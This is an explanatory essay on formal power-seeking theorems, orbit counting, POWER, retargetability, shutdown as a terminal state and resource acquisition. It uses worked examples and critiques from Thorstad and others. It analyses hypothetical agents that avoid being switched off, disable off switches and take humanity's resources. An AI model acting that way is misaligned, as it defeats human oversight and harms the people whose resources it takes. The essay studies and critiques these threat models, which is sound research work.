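# Power-seeking theorems and an agent's uncertainty about its values

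## Whose uncertainty does a distribution over reward functions describe?

Power-seeking theorems show that, in environments with the right structure, the best strategy for most goals an agent could have is to keep options open, avoid shutdown or gather resources. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 had already argued informally that very different goals give agents reason to use similar means, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. For example, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in existence, because an agent that no longer exists can neither make paperclips nor fetch coffee. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) built the best-known formal theory of instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The practical worry is that if nearly every goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown, designers who give it the wrong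 goal may be unable to change that goal.

Other researchers have proposed machines that are uncertain about what they ought to value. Such a machine would assign probabilities to several possible answers and revise them as it watches people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the design in three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

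Both lines of work centre on a probability distribution over reward functions, and they write it with the same symbols. Whether a theorem from one applies in the other depends on who holds the probabilities and what they are about.

### States, rewards and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states (complete descriptions of the situation at one moment), actions, and a rule that sets the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For a taxi, for example, the states are street corners, the actions are the turns the driver can take at each corner, and the rule is the street map.

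A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. If a driver's passenger is going to the station, the reward function might give 1 to the station and 0 to every other location. When the next passenger wants to go somewhere else, the 1 moves to that location, but the streets stay the same. The theorems use this separation by holding the map fixed and varying the reward function.

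Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by a factor of γ for every step the agent has to wait, so the agent tries to maximise R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so on, where R(s₁) is the reward of the state it reaches after one step. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts for 0.729. An agent with γ near 0 goes for the largest reward it can get at the next step, while one with γ near 1 cares almost entirely about where it will end up permanently. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal for a given reward function and discount rate if no other policy collects a larger discounted total.

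Engineers mostly use reward differently, as a training signal that shapes a system which may or may not come to pursue reward. Alexander Turner, the lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, now considers this difference very important. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's popular account of the theorems, Turner calls the account "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorems concern agents that do optimise the reward function, however they acquired it.

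Suppose the driver now picks up a passenger who is on the phone and has not given an address. One fare in five from this rank goes to the airport, so the driver's prior probability of an airport trip, held before looking at the evidence, is 0.2. Then the driver notices a suitcase. If 80 per cent of airport passengers carry one and 10 per cent of the others do, the posterior probability of an airport trip is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or two thirds. Each address the driver is considering corresponds to a reward function. When an agent considers reward functions as candidate answers to what it ought to value, they are its value hypotheses, and its probabilities over them after learning from data are its value posterior.

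### An observer, a count and an undecided agent

A reward distribution is any probability distribution over reward functions. The definition doesn't specify whose uncertainty the distribution describes, and people interpret it in at least three ways.

A distribution over reward functions can describe an observer's uncertainty about an agent's goal. A taxi dispatcher who doesn't know the address, though the driver does, can still judge that a driver leaving from here will probably take the ring road. J. Dmitri Gallow adopts this reading in *Instrumental Divergence*, which spreads probabilities over everything a superintelligent agent called Sia might want and tells the reader to "think of this as our probability distribution over Sia's desires". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise uses a randomly generated utility function (a score for each final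 outcome) to represent ignorance about an agent's final goals. Tarsney reasons that someone who knows nothing about a goal has no grounds for expecting it to favour one outcome over another, so the distribution should stay the same when outcomes swap their scores. Tarsney calls such a distribution symmetric; the standard term in probability theory is exchangeable.

One can also count without assuming any uncertainty, for example by counting the addresses on the map for which the ring road is the quickest route. The word "most" in the theorem of Turner and colleagues refers to a count of this sort. They take a reward function, permute which states get which rewards to produce all its versions (its orbit), and compare how many versions favour each action. They say explicitly that the results do not require anyone to be uncertain and hold even when the observer knows the goal exactly. In a footnote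 they add that the count gives every version equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice.

So a count of reward functions supports a forecast only with a further assumption about where goals come from. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training picks a reward function at random, with equal chances, from the training-compatible goal set, which contains the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much from counts without such an assumption, because an agent acts on its own values and not on permuted versions of them. Thorstad's example is a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can write down a reward function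 with those values swapped, but it does not follow that the person came anywhere near having it. The objection seems right about a count alone, but it leaves open how easily a particular training process could have produced the permuted goals.

The taxi driver whose passenger is still on the phone, by contrast, is a single agent who has to choose a road without knowing the address. Suppose the ring road is a minute faster than the city streets for nine addresses in ten, but half an hour slower for the tenth, because there is no exit for miles. Of a hundred drivers who know their addresses, about ninety will take the ring road. The driver who doesn't know the address, and won't find out in time, should take the city streets, because the expected saving from the ring road is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 30 = −2.1 minutes. An uninformed agent can therefore be right to reject the option that ninety per cent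 of informed agents choose.

An agent in this position maximises expected reward. It multiplies the reward each value hypothesis assigns to a course of action by that hypothesis's probability, then adds the results. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall the well-known fact that such an agent, if it will learn nothing more, behaves exactly as though the distribution's mean reward were its one known goal.

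The agent may act differently if it expects to learn more. If the passenger will hang up within half a minute, the driver can circle the block, hear the address, and take the ring road in the nine cases out of ten where it helps. The expected gain is 0.9 minutes minus the half minute of circling, or 0.4 minutes, which is better than choosing either road immediately. A contributor to *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about software. Replacing a known reward function in the code with a distribution over reward functions matters only while there is still something to find out.

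### The same model under two descriptions

Authors do not always distinguish these readings. Turner and colleagues introduce the distribution as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function" when they define the probability that an action is optimal. Thorstad, presenting the same model, writes that "agents have some credences c over possible reward functions" (a credence is a degree of belief), and soon after refers to "any credences we might have about reward". The agent in the worked example in Thorstad's criticism has a definite list of values and no doubts about them.

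The proofs hold whether the credences belong to an observer or to the agent, but the results mean different things in each case. For an observer, the probability that an action is optimal is a forecast of what the agent will do. For the agent, it is the agent's confidence that the action is best, and an agent that maximises expected reward does not choose by that confidence. The driver, for example, is ninety per cent confident that the ring road is quickest but rightly avoids it, because another route has a higher expected reward.

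POWER, the other central quantity in this literature, can also be read from the point of view of either an observer or an agent uncertain about its own goals. Turner and colleagues define a state's POWER as the average, over a reward distribution, of the best value obtainable from that state, normalised and excluding the present step. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a follow-up that corrects an earlier interpretation of the theorem, uses an example to show that the state with the most POWER need not be the one that most goals favour. A school leaver can go to college and then enter either of two careers, or go to trade school for a third career and still attend college afterwards. If every ranking of the careers is equally likely, two thirds of school leavers who know what they want go straight to college. Trade school nevertheless has more POWER, because all three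 careers remain open from there. An observer therefore cannot assume that agents always head for the state with the most POWER. But a school leaver who doesn't yet know which career is worth having, and expects to find out during training, may take the same fact as a good reason to start at trade school, provided the delay does little harm.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) deliberately uses the distribution to describe the agent's own uncertainty. It applies the definition of POWER to an assistant that does not yet know its true reward function and will learn it from a person later, so POWER becomes part of the agent's own reasons for acting. In one of the paper's examples, an Uber driver without a customer does well to wait where many probable customers are within easy reach.

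### Why it matters who is unsure

In proposals for safe machines, uncertainty about values is meant to give the machine a reason to consult people and to leave its off switch alone. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine has this reason because it is unsure what the person prefers and because the person is reasonably good at choosing what they prefer, and both conditions are needed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine without uncertainty will not keep its switch working if the person makes mistakes.

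A question is worth asking before a decision only if some answer would change the decision. If every address a passenger might give is across the river, a taxi driver can cross the bridge first and ask for the address afterward. Similarly, if a machine is uncertain about what people want, but gaining resources or security against shutdown is the best first step under every hypothesis it considers, its uncertainty gives it much less reason to consult people before it gains that power.

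*Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* argues that an assistant with a poor grasp of its user's values can sometimes serve the user well by pursuing subgoals that many different values share. This is reassuring as long as the user keeps control of what the assistant gathers. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent sharing an environment with people may stop them from correcting it.

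Much therefore depends on whether the value hypotheses agree, and we cannot settle that from the observer's reading alone. Tarsney's argument for exchangeability starts from complete ignorance. A machine that has learned from people during training is not completely ignorant, and its value posterior may treat some states very differently from others.

### Two doors

A small example distinguishes the readings. An agent can go through only one of two doors. The left door leads to a final state, A, where the agent stays. The right door leads to a room from which the agent can go to any one of three other final states, B, C or D. Only the final states affect the agent's reward, and there is no discounting.

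The reward of each final state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Knowing the reward of A therefore gives no information about the reward of B, and each state has an average reward of one half. The distribution is exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels on any two of the four states leaves it unchanged.

An agent that knows all four rewards goes to the largest. An observer who does not know the rewards can ask how often the largest is behind the left door. An agent that does not know them must still choose a door, and its choice may depend on whether it will be told the rewards before picking among B, C and D.

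## What do the theorems about most reward functions prove?

Suppose the agent in front of the two doors knows that its rewards are 0.9 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.7 for D. It goes left, because A is the best final state and only the left door leads there. The same four numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. A gets the 0.9 in six of them, because the other three numbers can be arranged among B, C and D in six ways. In the other 18, the 0.9 goes to a state behind the right door. The right door is therefore best for three quarters of these 24 reward functions, though not for the one the agent has.

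Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind, which also cover environments with loops, chance events and discounting. They compare what an agent can do after one choice with what it can do after another, then count versions of a reward function or of a reward distribution.

### Options as visit distributions

The first step is to describe what an agent can do without mentioning reward. Each policy, started from a given state, has a visit distribution: a list with one entry per state, giving the expected number of visits to that state. A visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ visits, so the entry for a state x is

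f(x) = Pr(in x at step 0) + γ · Pr(in x at step 1) + γ² · Pr(in x at step 2) + …

At γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the left door has an entry of 1 for the starting point and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for A, where it stays forever. An agent that takes the right door and goes on to D has an entry of 1 for the starting point, 0.9 for the room and 8.1 for D. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

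A policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward. With the rewards above, and zero reward for the starting point and the room, going left has a value of 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 and going to D has a value of 8.1 × 0.7 = 5.67. A state's optimal value, V*, is the highest value that any of its visit distributions gives.

The environment alone determines the visit distributions, so we can compare the two sides of a fork without knowing the agent's goal. The comparison can ignore any option that no reward function makes the only best plan. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two neighbouring states can also alternate between them forever, but alternating is never the only best plan.

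### The formula for POWER

As a formula, POWER is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E stands for the average over the reward distribution. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the present state, because the agent is already there and can do nothing about it. The factor in front keeps the number finite. Without it, the value would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1, since the visits add up to 1/(1 − γ).

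From A the agent can only stay where it is, so the POWER of A is A's average reward. That is 1/2 if each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From the room the agent can pick the best of three states, and the largest of three such draws averages 3/4. (This is an average reward, not the share of 18 versions in 24, which also equals 3/4.) Both figures hold at every discount rate. An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER, so the right door seeks more POWER than the left.

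It matters that the doors are one-way. If an agent can step back and forth between two states with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. So when γ is near 1, a move that the agent can immediately undo hardly changes its POWER.

POWER also depends heavily on the reward distribution. Suppose a distribution draws A's reward uniformly between 0.8 and 1, and the rewards of B, C and D independently and uniformly between 0 and 0.5. Then A has a POWER of 0.9 and the room only 0.375, even though the room still leads to three states and A to none. Turner and colleagues give a more extreme case: if the only rewarded state is a dead end that the agent can never leave, that state has the highest POWER. So one can prove that the room has more POWER for most versions of any distribution, but not for every distribution.

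### One vote for each version

We can permute a reward distribution just as we permute a reward function. The orbit of the lopsided distribution above has four versions, one for each state that could get the high range. A known reward function is the special case of a distribution that puts all its probability on one function. The orbit of the function with rewards 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 has 24 versions.

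Now take two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of the room and the POWER of A, or the probability that the right door is optimal and the probability that the left door is. Call them f₁ and f₂. By definition, f₁ is at least f₂ "for most" distributions if every orbit satisfies the following:

(number of versions with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of versions with f₁ < f₂)

Turner and colleagues compare this to an election in which each version of the distribution counts as one vote and ties are not counted. In the orbit of the lopsided distribution, the right door wins three votes to one, both for POWER and for the probability of being optimal.

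The definition is weaker than the everyday word "most" in one respect, because an even split satisfies it. If every state has the same reward, no version favours either door and the vote is 0–0. The theorems therefore add that the reverse relation fails when the larger set of options has an undominated option left over after matching the smaller set. This means that at least some orbits have a strict majority for the larger set.

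### The swap argument

The proof pairs versions of a reward distribution. Suppose A has more POWER than the room under some distribution. Swapping the labels A and B gives each state the other's rewards, and three comparisons follow.

- A's new POWER is B's old average reward. This is no higher than the room's old POWER, since from the room the agent could have gone to B.
- The room's old POWER was lower than A's old POWER, by assumption.
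- A's old average reward now belongs to B, and the agent can still reach B from the room, so the room's new POWER is at least as high as A's old POWER.

A's new POWER is therefore lower than the room's. So each version that favours A has a partner that favours the room. No two versions share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original version. The versions that favour A therefore cannot outnumber those that favour the room. The same reasoning works for the probability that a door is optimal, with "the probability that A is best" in place of "A's average reward".

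In the general case, one set of options contains a copy of another if some swap of state labels turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. Under Proposition 6.6, a state has at least as much POWER as another for most distributions, at every discount rate, if its options contain a copy of the other state's undominated options. Proposition 6.9 compares actions, both by their POWER and by their probability of being optimal. The POWER result requires that the action with fewer options not lead back to the fork, and the optimality result requires that the agent have no third way of reaching the states on either branch.

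The two doors do not meet these requirements at discount rates below 1. The left door leads to A in one step, while the right door leads to B in two, through the room, and relabelling cannot change the number of steps. If we add a corridor behind the left door, Proposition 6.9 applies. The swap then exchanges the corridor with the room and A with B, leaving C and D unmatched.

Having more options is not enough if the larger set doesn't contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one. For example, a drinker might choose between a guaranteed cup of tea and two drinks machines. One machine gives coffee 70 per cent of the time and juice otherwise, and the other gives juice 70 per cent of the time and coffee otherwise. The drinker values two of the three drinks at 1 and the third at 0. If tea is worth 0, the machines are better. If coffee or juice is worth 0, tea is worth 1 and the better machine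 only 0.7. Tea is therefore the better choice in two of the three cases. This can happen because relabelling the drinks cannot turn a certain drink into a gamble, so the machines include no copy of the tea option. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their symmetry conditions hard to satisfy, and leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

### Shutdown as a final state

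Theorem 6.13 applies more widely because it depends only on where the agent ends up. It concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future (the case γ = 1), so the time taken to reach a state makes no difference. Each option can be described by the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution. The agent at the two doors has four of these. In each, it spends all its time in one state: A, B, C or D. The extra step through the room no longer matters, so the example doesn't need the corridor.

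The theorem compares two sets of long-run options. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, then for most distributions the larger is at least as likely to contain an optimal option. The theorem requires that neither set share states with the remaining undominated options. An option is optimal only if no other option beats it, so the swap must leave those remaining options unchanged.

In Corollary 6.14, the smaller set is a single state in which the agent can stay forever, and the larger set is everything else. The corollary requires only one other state where the agent could stay forever, since the proof can swap the two. If there is a third, some orbits have a strict majority against the first state. So for most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward does not end up in any particular one of these states.

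This becomes a result about shutdown if the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent can never leave. The agent can then end up elsewhere only by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but dropping the usual score. When a ghost is just to the left, going left ends the game, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run options open. For most reward functions it is better not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like Pac-Man's score. From this they infer that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

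The inference depends on how the modeller defines the states. Suppose a robot can be off in any of five places, can stay on forever in only three, and has a different reward for each of these eight states. The corollary still holds for each off state separately, since each is the best of the eight in only an eighth of the versions. But in five eighths of the versions, a majority, the best state is one of the off states. The conclusion that agents avoid shutdown therefore needs a model with fewer ways of being off than of staying on. Such a model seems natural if the agent's goal cannot depend on what happens after it stops, and less natural if the goal concerns what happens afterwards.

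The corollary also does not determine which route an agent takes. A robot may have no reason to idle forever at the centre of a room and still cross that spot on the way to somewhere else. Agents also do not always take the step that leads to more POWER, as the example of the school leaver choosing between college and trade school showed. The two results do agree at a fork where each branch leads to its own separate set of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. POWER changes continuously with γ, so a strict difference in POWER at γ = 1 persists for agents that discount slightly, provided γ is close enough to 1. The paper does not establish the matching claim about which action is optimal for these agents.

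### A majority of versions and a single distribution

For any given reward distribution, these theorems guarantee only that, among the versions in its orbit that favour one side, at least half favour the larger set. A particular distribution need not favour power. The lopsided distribution, with A's reward above 0.8 and the others below 0.5, makes the left door optimal with probability 1. Three of its four versions favour the right door, as the theorem requires, but an observer with good reason to believe in this particular version should still forecast that the agent goes left.

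The theorem applies to the distribution itself in one case, when the distribution is exchangeable. Its orbit then has only one member, so by Lemma B.3 whatever holds for most versions must hold for that distribution. One example is drawing each state's reward independently from the same range. Another is randomly assigning the numbers 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 to the states, one to each, although these rewards are not independent, because once one state gets the 0.9, no other state can. In both examples, the probability that the right door is best is 3/4.

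For any other distribution, the count alone does not give a probability. In their closing discussion, Turner and colleagues argue that someone with no prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. They say that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

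That last point is plausible, but the count is not evidence for or against it. If a designer wants the agent to go left and puts the 0.9 on A in 99 attempts out of 100, the agent will go left 99 times in 100, and the count over the orbit will still be 18 to 6. The count measures how many of the possible permutations would send the agent right, which is a reason to take care. How often designers produce one of those permutations is a separate, empirical question. Turner and colleagues say that they have not mathematically proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. Their theorems assume a finite, fully observed environment and an exactly optimal policy, and they note that real systems rarely learn optimal policies.

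### Agents that do not maximise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the assumption that the agent is optimal. It shows that the swap argument requires only that permuting the agent's goal can redirect its choice.

Consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and chooses between the doors with probabilities p(left | θ) and p(right | θ). The procedure is retargetable from left to right if there is some permutation φ such that

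whenever p(left | θ) > p(right | θ), p(left | φ·θ) < p(right | φ·θ)

where φ·θ is the permuted parameter. Such a procedure favours the right door for at least as many versions of each parameter as it favours the left, because φ again pairs each left-favouring version with its own right-favouring partner.

Several permutations give a stronger result. A procedure is n-fold retargetable if, for every orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions. Each must turn every left-favouring version into a right-favouring one, and the permuted parameters must stay in the set under consideration. Two different permutations must also never produce the same version, even when applied to different left-favouring versions. Each left-favouring version then has n right-favouring partners of its own, so right-favouring versions are at least n times as numerous. At least n/(n + 1) of the orbit therefore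 favours the right door or is indifferent.

For a maximiser at the two doors, n is 3 because the 0.9 on A can swap places with the number on B, C or D. The guaranteed share is therefore 3/4, which matches the 18 versions in 24. This settles Turner and colleagues' question in the earlier paper about whether a million such swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one.

The table applies five procedures to the same 24 versions and counts which door each procedure is more likely to choose.

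| Procedure | Left likelier | Equal | Right likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the final state with the highest reward | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Choose the final state with the lowest reward | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Choose at random among final states worth at least 0.6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Choose a final state at random | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Always go left | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The third procedure is a satisficer, an agent that accepts anything good enough. In every version, two final states meet the threshold of 0.6. If A is one of them, the satisficer is equally likely to go left or right, and if A is not, it must go right. So the satisficer never favours the left door, even though it does not try to maximise reward. Choosing at random from the better half of the options, which is a simple form of quantilizer, gives the same counts. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers.

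Turner and Tadepalli prove the n-fold majority for every procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities, provided that the larger set contains n copies of the smaller and the swaps leave the full set of available options unchanged. If we relabel the states and move their rewards with them, the list of expected utilities stays the same, and such a procedure chooses each value with the same probability as before. So when the 0.9 moves from A to B, B is chosen with the probability that A had. Since B is behind the right door, the chance of choosing something behind that door is at least the chance of choosing B.

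The fourth row of the table shows how little the theorem assumes about an agent. A procedure that picks its destination by lottery has no goal, yet it favours the right door in all 24 versions because three of the four destinations are behind that door. "Seeking power" in this theorem means tending to end up in the larger set of outcomes, in environments where an agent has to keep its options open to reach that set. The lottery must be over destinations, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to driving to a randomly chosen place instead of turning the steering wheel at random.

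The last procedure is the only one the result doesn't cover, because it goes left whatever its parameter is, so no permutation can make it go right. Restricting the parameters has the same effect. If we consider only reward functions that give A the highest reward, a maximiser always goes left. The second of the three conditions fails because every swap that would send the maximiser right produces a reward function outside the permitted set.

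### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli work through a larger case, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player starts on a platform in a closed room and can move up, left or right, climb down a ladder, or jump.

They begin with the first move alone. If each of the five moves has its own reward and the agent takes the best one, four swaps can transfer the top reward from "down" to another move. At least four fifths of the permuted versions of the rewards therefore favour some move other than down, or are indifferent. This holds even if every other move would kill the player. But if rewards in that same game belong to final outcomes instead of moves, most versions favour going down the ladder, since the player has to survive to reach most outcomes. The two counts give opposite results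 for the same game and the same maximiser, so a count over permutations means little unless we know what the rewards attach to.

In the next analysis, the reward depends on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, because the player can then be in more places and carry more combinations of items. If a reward function can give every screen its own number, a maximiser favours leaving by a factor of at least n. Here n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down. Turner and Tadepalli do not calculate n, but it must be very large.

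But people rarely write reward functions that way. A designer is more likely to choose one number for each kind of item, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. If the player stays in the first room, they can finish with the key or with nothing. If they leave, they can also finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. The key's value can therefore be swapped with three other values, so for positive values the guaranteed factor is 3. This more compact way of writing goals reduces an enormous majority to three to one, even though the environment is the same.

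The last part of the analysis concerns agents that learn. For these agents, the training process can be retargetable, and the trained policy may seek power. For the first move, Turner and Tadepalli consider a simple learner that usually repeats the best move it has found but explores at random with a small probability ε. After T trials, it has learned to take the best move with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ, which is about 92 per cent when ε is 0.1 and T is 100. Assigning the highest reward to a different move therefore changes what the agent learns to do, and the fourfold majority also holds for this learner.

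The argument about the whole of *Montezuma's Revenge* is based on the game's map and other researchers' results. DQN, a deep learning method from 2015, scored zero. It never obtained the first key, so it never left the first room, and changing the values of the items could not have redirected it to the rooms beyond. A more capable method could explore three more rooms and find the sword there. If it learns to stay for the key when the key is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values will make it leave for the sword. Go-Explore, a later method built for thorough exploration, should be even easier to redirect.

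Turner and Tadepalli conjecture from this that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a method that can train an agent for many tasks can steer it towards many outcomes. They also suggest, but label as speculation, that changing the reward in advanced training would change the goals a system comes to hold, and that most settings would produce systems that seek power in the real world. They say their results give no cause for concern if the agent shares human interests, is not retargetable, or is retargetable only in its immediate actions and not in the outcomes it brings about.

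## Why would an agent use up the parts of the world it does not care about?

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove a theorem about resources that does not rely on permuting goals. It concerns a single agent with a single goal, and a part of the world that makes no difference to that goal. The agent will take resources from that part if taking them uses up no more resources than it yields and they help at all with the goal elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares were partly answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who had suggested that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone.

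### Regions and cheap lunches

The model divides the universe into regions. At every step the agent picks an action for each region, which, with the region's current state, determines the region's next state. Some actions use resources, such as energy or machinery, and some produce them. The agent can't use the same resource in two regions at once, but it can move resources gained in one region to any other. Regions affect each other only through these shared resources.

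At the end, each region gets a score that depends on its final state, and the agent's utility is the sum of the scores:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows the plan with the highest total score that its resources allow. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score does not depend on the state the region ends in.

A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action yields something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind projects such as building solar panels, which take energy to make and later produce more than that. A free lunch needs no resources to start.

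The first theorem shows only that an agent can take resources from a region it is indifferent to and still act optimally. Suppose the region offers a "cheap lunch", a way to extract resources from it that uses only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle. Adding the lunch to that plan makes it no worse, so at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. Another optimal plan may still leave the region alone.

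The second theorem rules that out. Call the region h, and let u be the best total the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from h. Every optimal plan takes resources from h if the agent is indifferent to h and we can find a cheap lunch in h, and a plan for the other regions, such that

- the lunch needs only resources that the plan for the other regions leaves idle,
- the lunch supplies the extra resources that the plan needs, by the time it needs them, and
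- the plan scores more than u.

Carrying out the lunch and the plan together scores more than u outside h, plus the fixed score of h. Any plan that takes nothing new from h scores at most u outside h, plus the same fixed score, so its total is lower and it cannot be optimal.

A third theorem covers agents that care somewhat about h. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores that h can have. The agent still takes resources from h if the plan for the other regions scores more than u + Δ, because even the worst outcome in h lowers its score by at most Δ.

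Unlike the counting results, these theorems hold for every utility function that meets their conditions, and they don't require the environment to be symmetric. But they don't establish how many utility functions meet those conditions. If we drew every state's score at random from a continuous range, the agent would practically never be exactly indifferent to a region that can be in more than one state. The second theorem therefore matters most for goals that are not random, such as a goal that depends only on paperclips.

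The conclusion also guarantees only that the agent takes at least one action in h that yields new resources, which could be as small as removing a single atom. An agent strips the whole region only if each further unit of resources is still worth having.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which additional resources stay useful. Every region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each 1 multiplied by its region's weight.

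Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. Region a starts as four 0s and has a weight of 1. Region h, where people live, starts as four 1s and has a weight of w. The agent starts with no energy. If it takes nothing from h, the best it can do is burn two bits in a and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, so u = 2. If it burns all four bits in h, it can turn all four in a into 1s and score 4 there.

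When w is 0, the agent is indifferent to h and burns everything in it. When w is 0.25, leaving h alone gives 2 + 4 × 0.25 = 3 and burning it still gives 4, so the agent burns h even though it cares about it. The agent does better to leave h alone only when w is above 0.5. The third theorem gives the same threshold, since Δ is 4w here and 4 > 2 + 4w exactly when w < 0.5.

An indifferent agent burns all of h's bits, or all but one, whenever the other regions start with at least as many 0s as h has bits. To see why, suppose a plan leaves two bits of h unburned. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent can burn one of the two bits and turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains, the agent must have burned a bit outside h, because the energy from h was not enough to convert all the 0s. It would have done better to burn one of the two bits in h instead and, if the bit this saved was a 0, to burn the other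 to convert it.

An agent that cares about h may still change it. For any positive weight, an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in h, because with two the agent could burn one to convert the other. If the people in h like the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, they lose it at every weight, because the agent burns their bits at low weights and fills the region with as many 1s as it can at high weights. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent never leaves h alone, though this isn't quite true of a region that already consists of 1s, as the example with w above 0.5 shows.

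### How much the model establishes

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the mathematics but thinks it does little to show that machines will disempower humanity. The first two theorems concern agents that do not care about people at all, and it was already clear without a theorem that such agents would treat people badly. Thorstad compares them to someone who doesn't care about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The wider argument needs a claim about many kinds of agents, including those that do care about people.

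This criticism of how far the theorems reach seems right, but the theorems are still enough to answer Tipler. Someone who expects an indifferent machine to ignore us has to argue that it would lose more by taking our resources than it would gain. Plentiful energy in the asteroid belt doesn't show this, since the machine can take both. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about a hundred million more on average. They respond similarly to the hope that machines will prefer to trade with us. In their model, the agent trades as long as trading brings in more than taking, which may stop being true once the agent is much more powerful than all of humanity.

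For agents that do care about people, Thorstad objects that the third theorem shows only that they make trade-offs, as any government does between its regions, and gives no reason to expect catastrophic ones. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad describes two ways an agent could make a catastrophic trade-off. It could give human disempowerment much too little weight, or it could value some other goal so highly that the goal outweighs everything else. In the third theorem, the first corresponds to a small Δ and the second to a large gain over u. The model does not show that either is likely. It does suggest that the second becomes a bigger worry as agents become more capable, because a more capable agent may get more out of the same resources while Δ stays the same.

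Thorstad suggests preventing this by limiting an agent's utility. A limit would help with an agent that cares about h, since a large enough Δ would then outweigh anything the agent could gain elsewhere, but it would not help with an indifferent agent. Every utility function in the model already has a limit, because the model has finitely many states, and the second theorem still holds.

Thorstad also objects that designers choose the weights and could easily give the human region a large one, so that resources would flow into it. But as the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 shows, a large weight protects people only if the score for their region reflects what they want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a machine's score is unlikely to do so, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the machine's. Thorstad correctly points out that their theorems do not support this claim.

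Thorstad also complains that the agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't, although existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. But an agent can predict those judgements accurately and still give them no weight in its utility, and the model concerns only that weight. Thorstad also distinguishes understanding from motivation, and says that anyone who expects machines to lack the motivation to act morally must argue for it. The theorems contain no argument that machines would lack this motivation.

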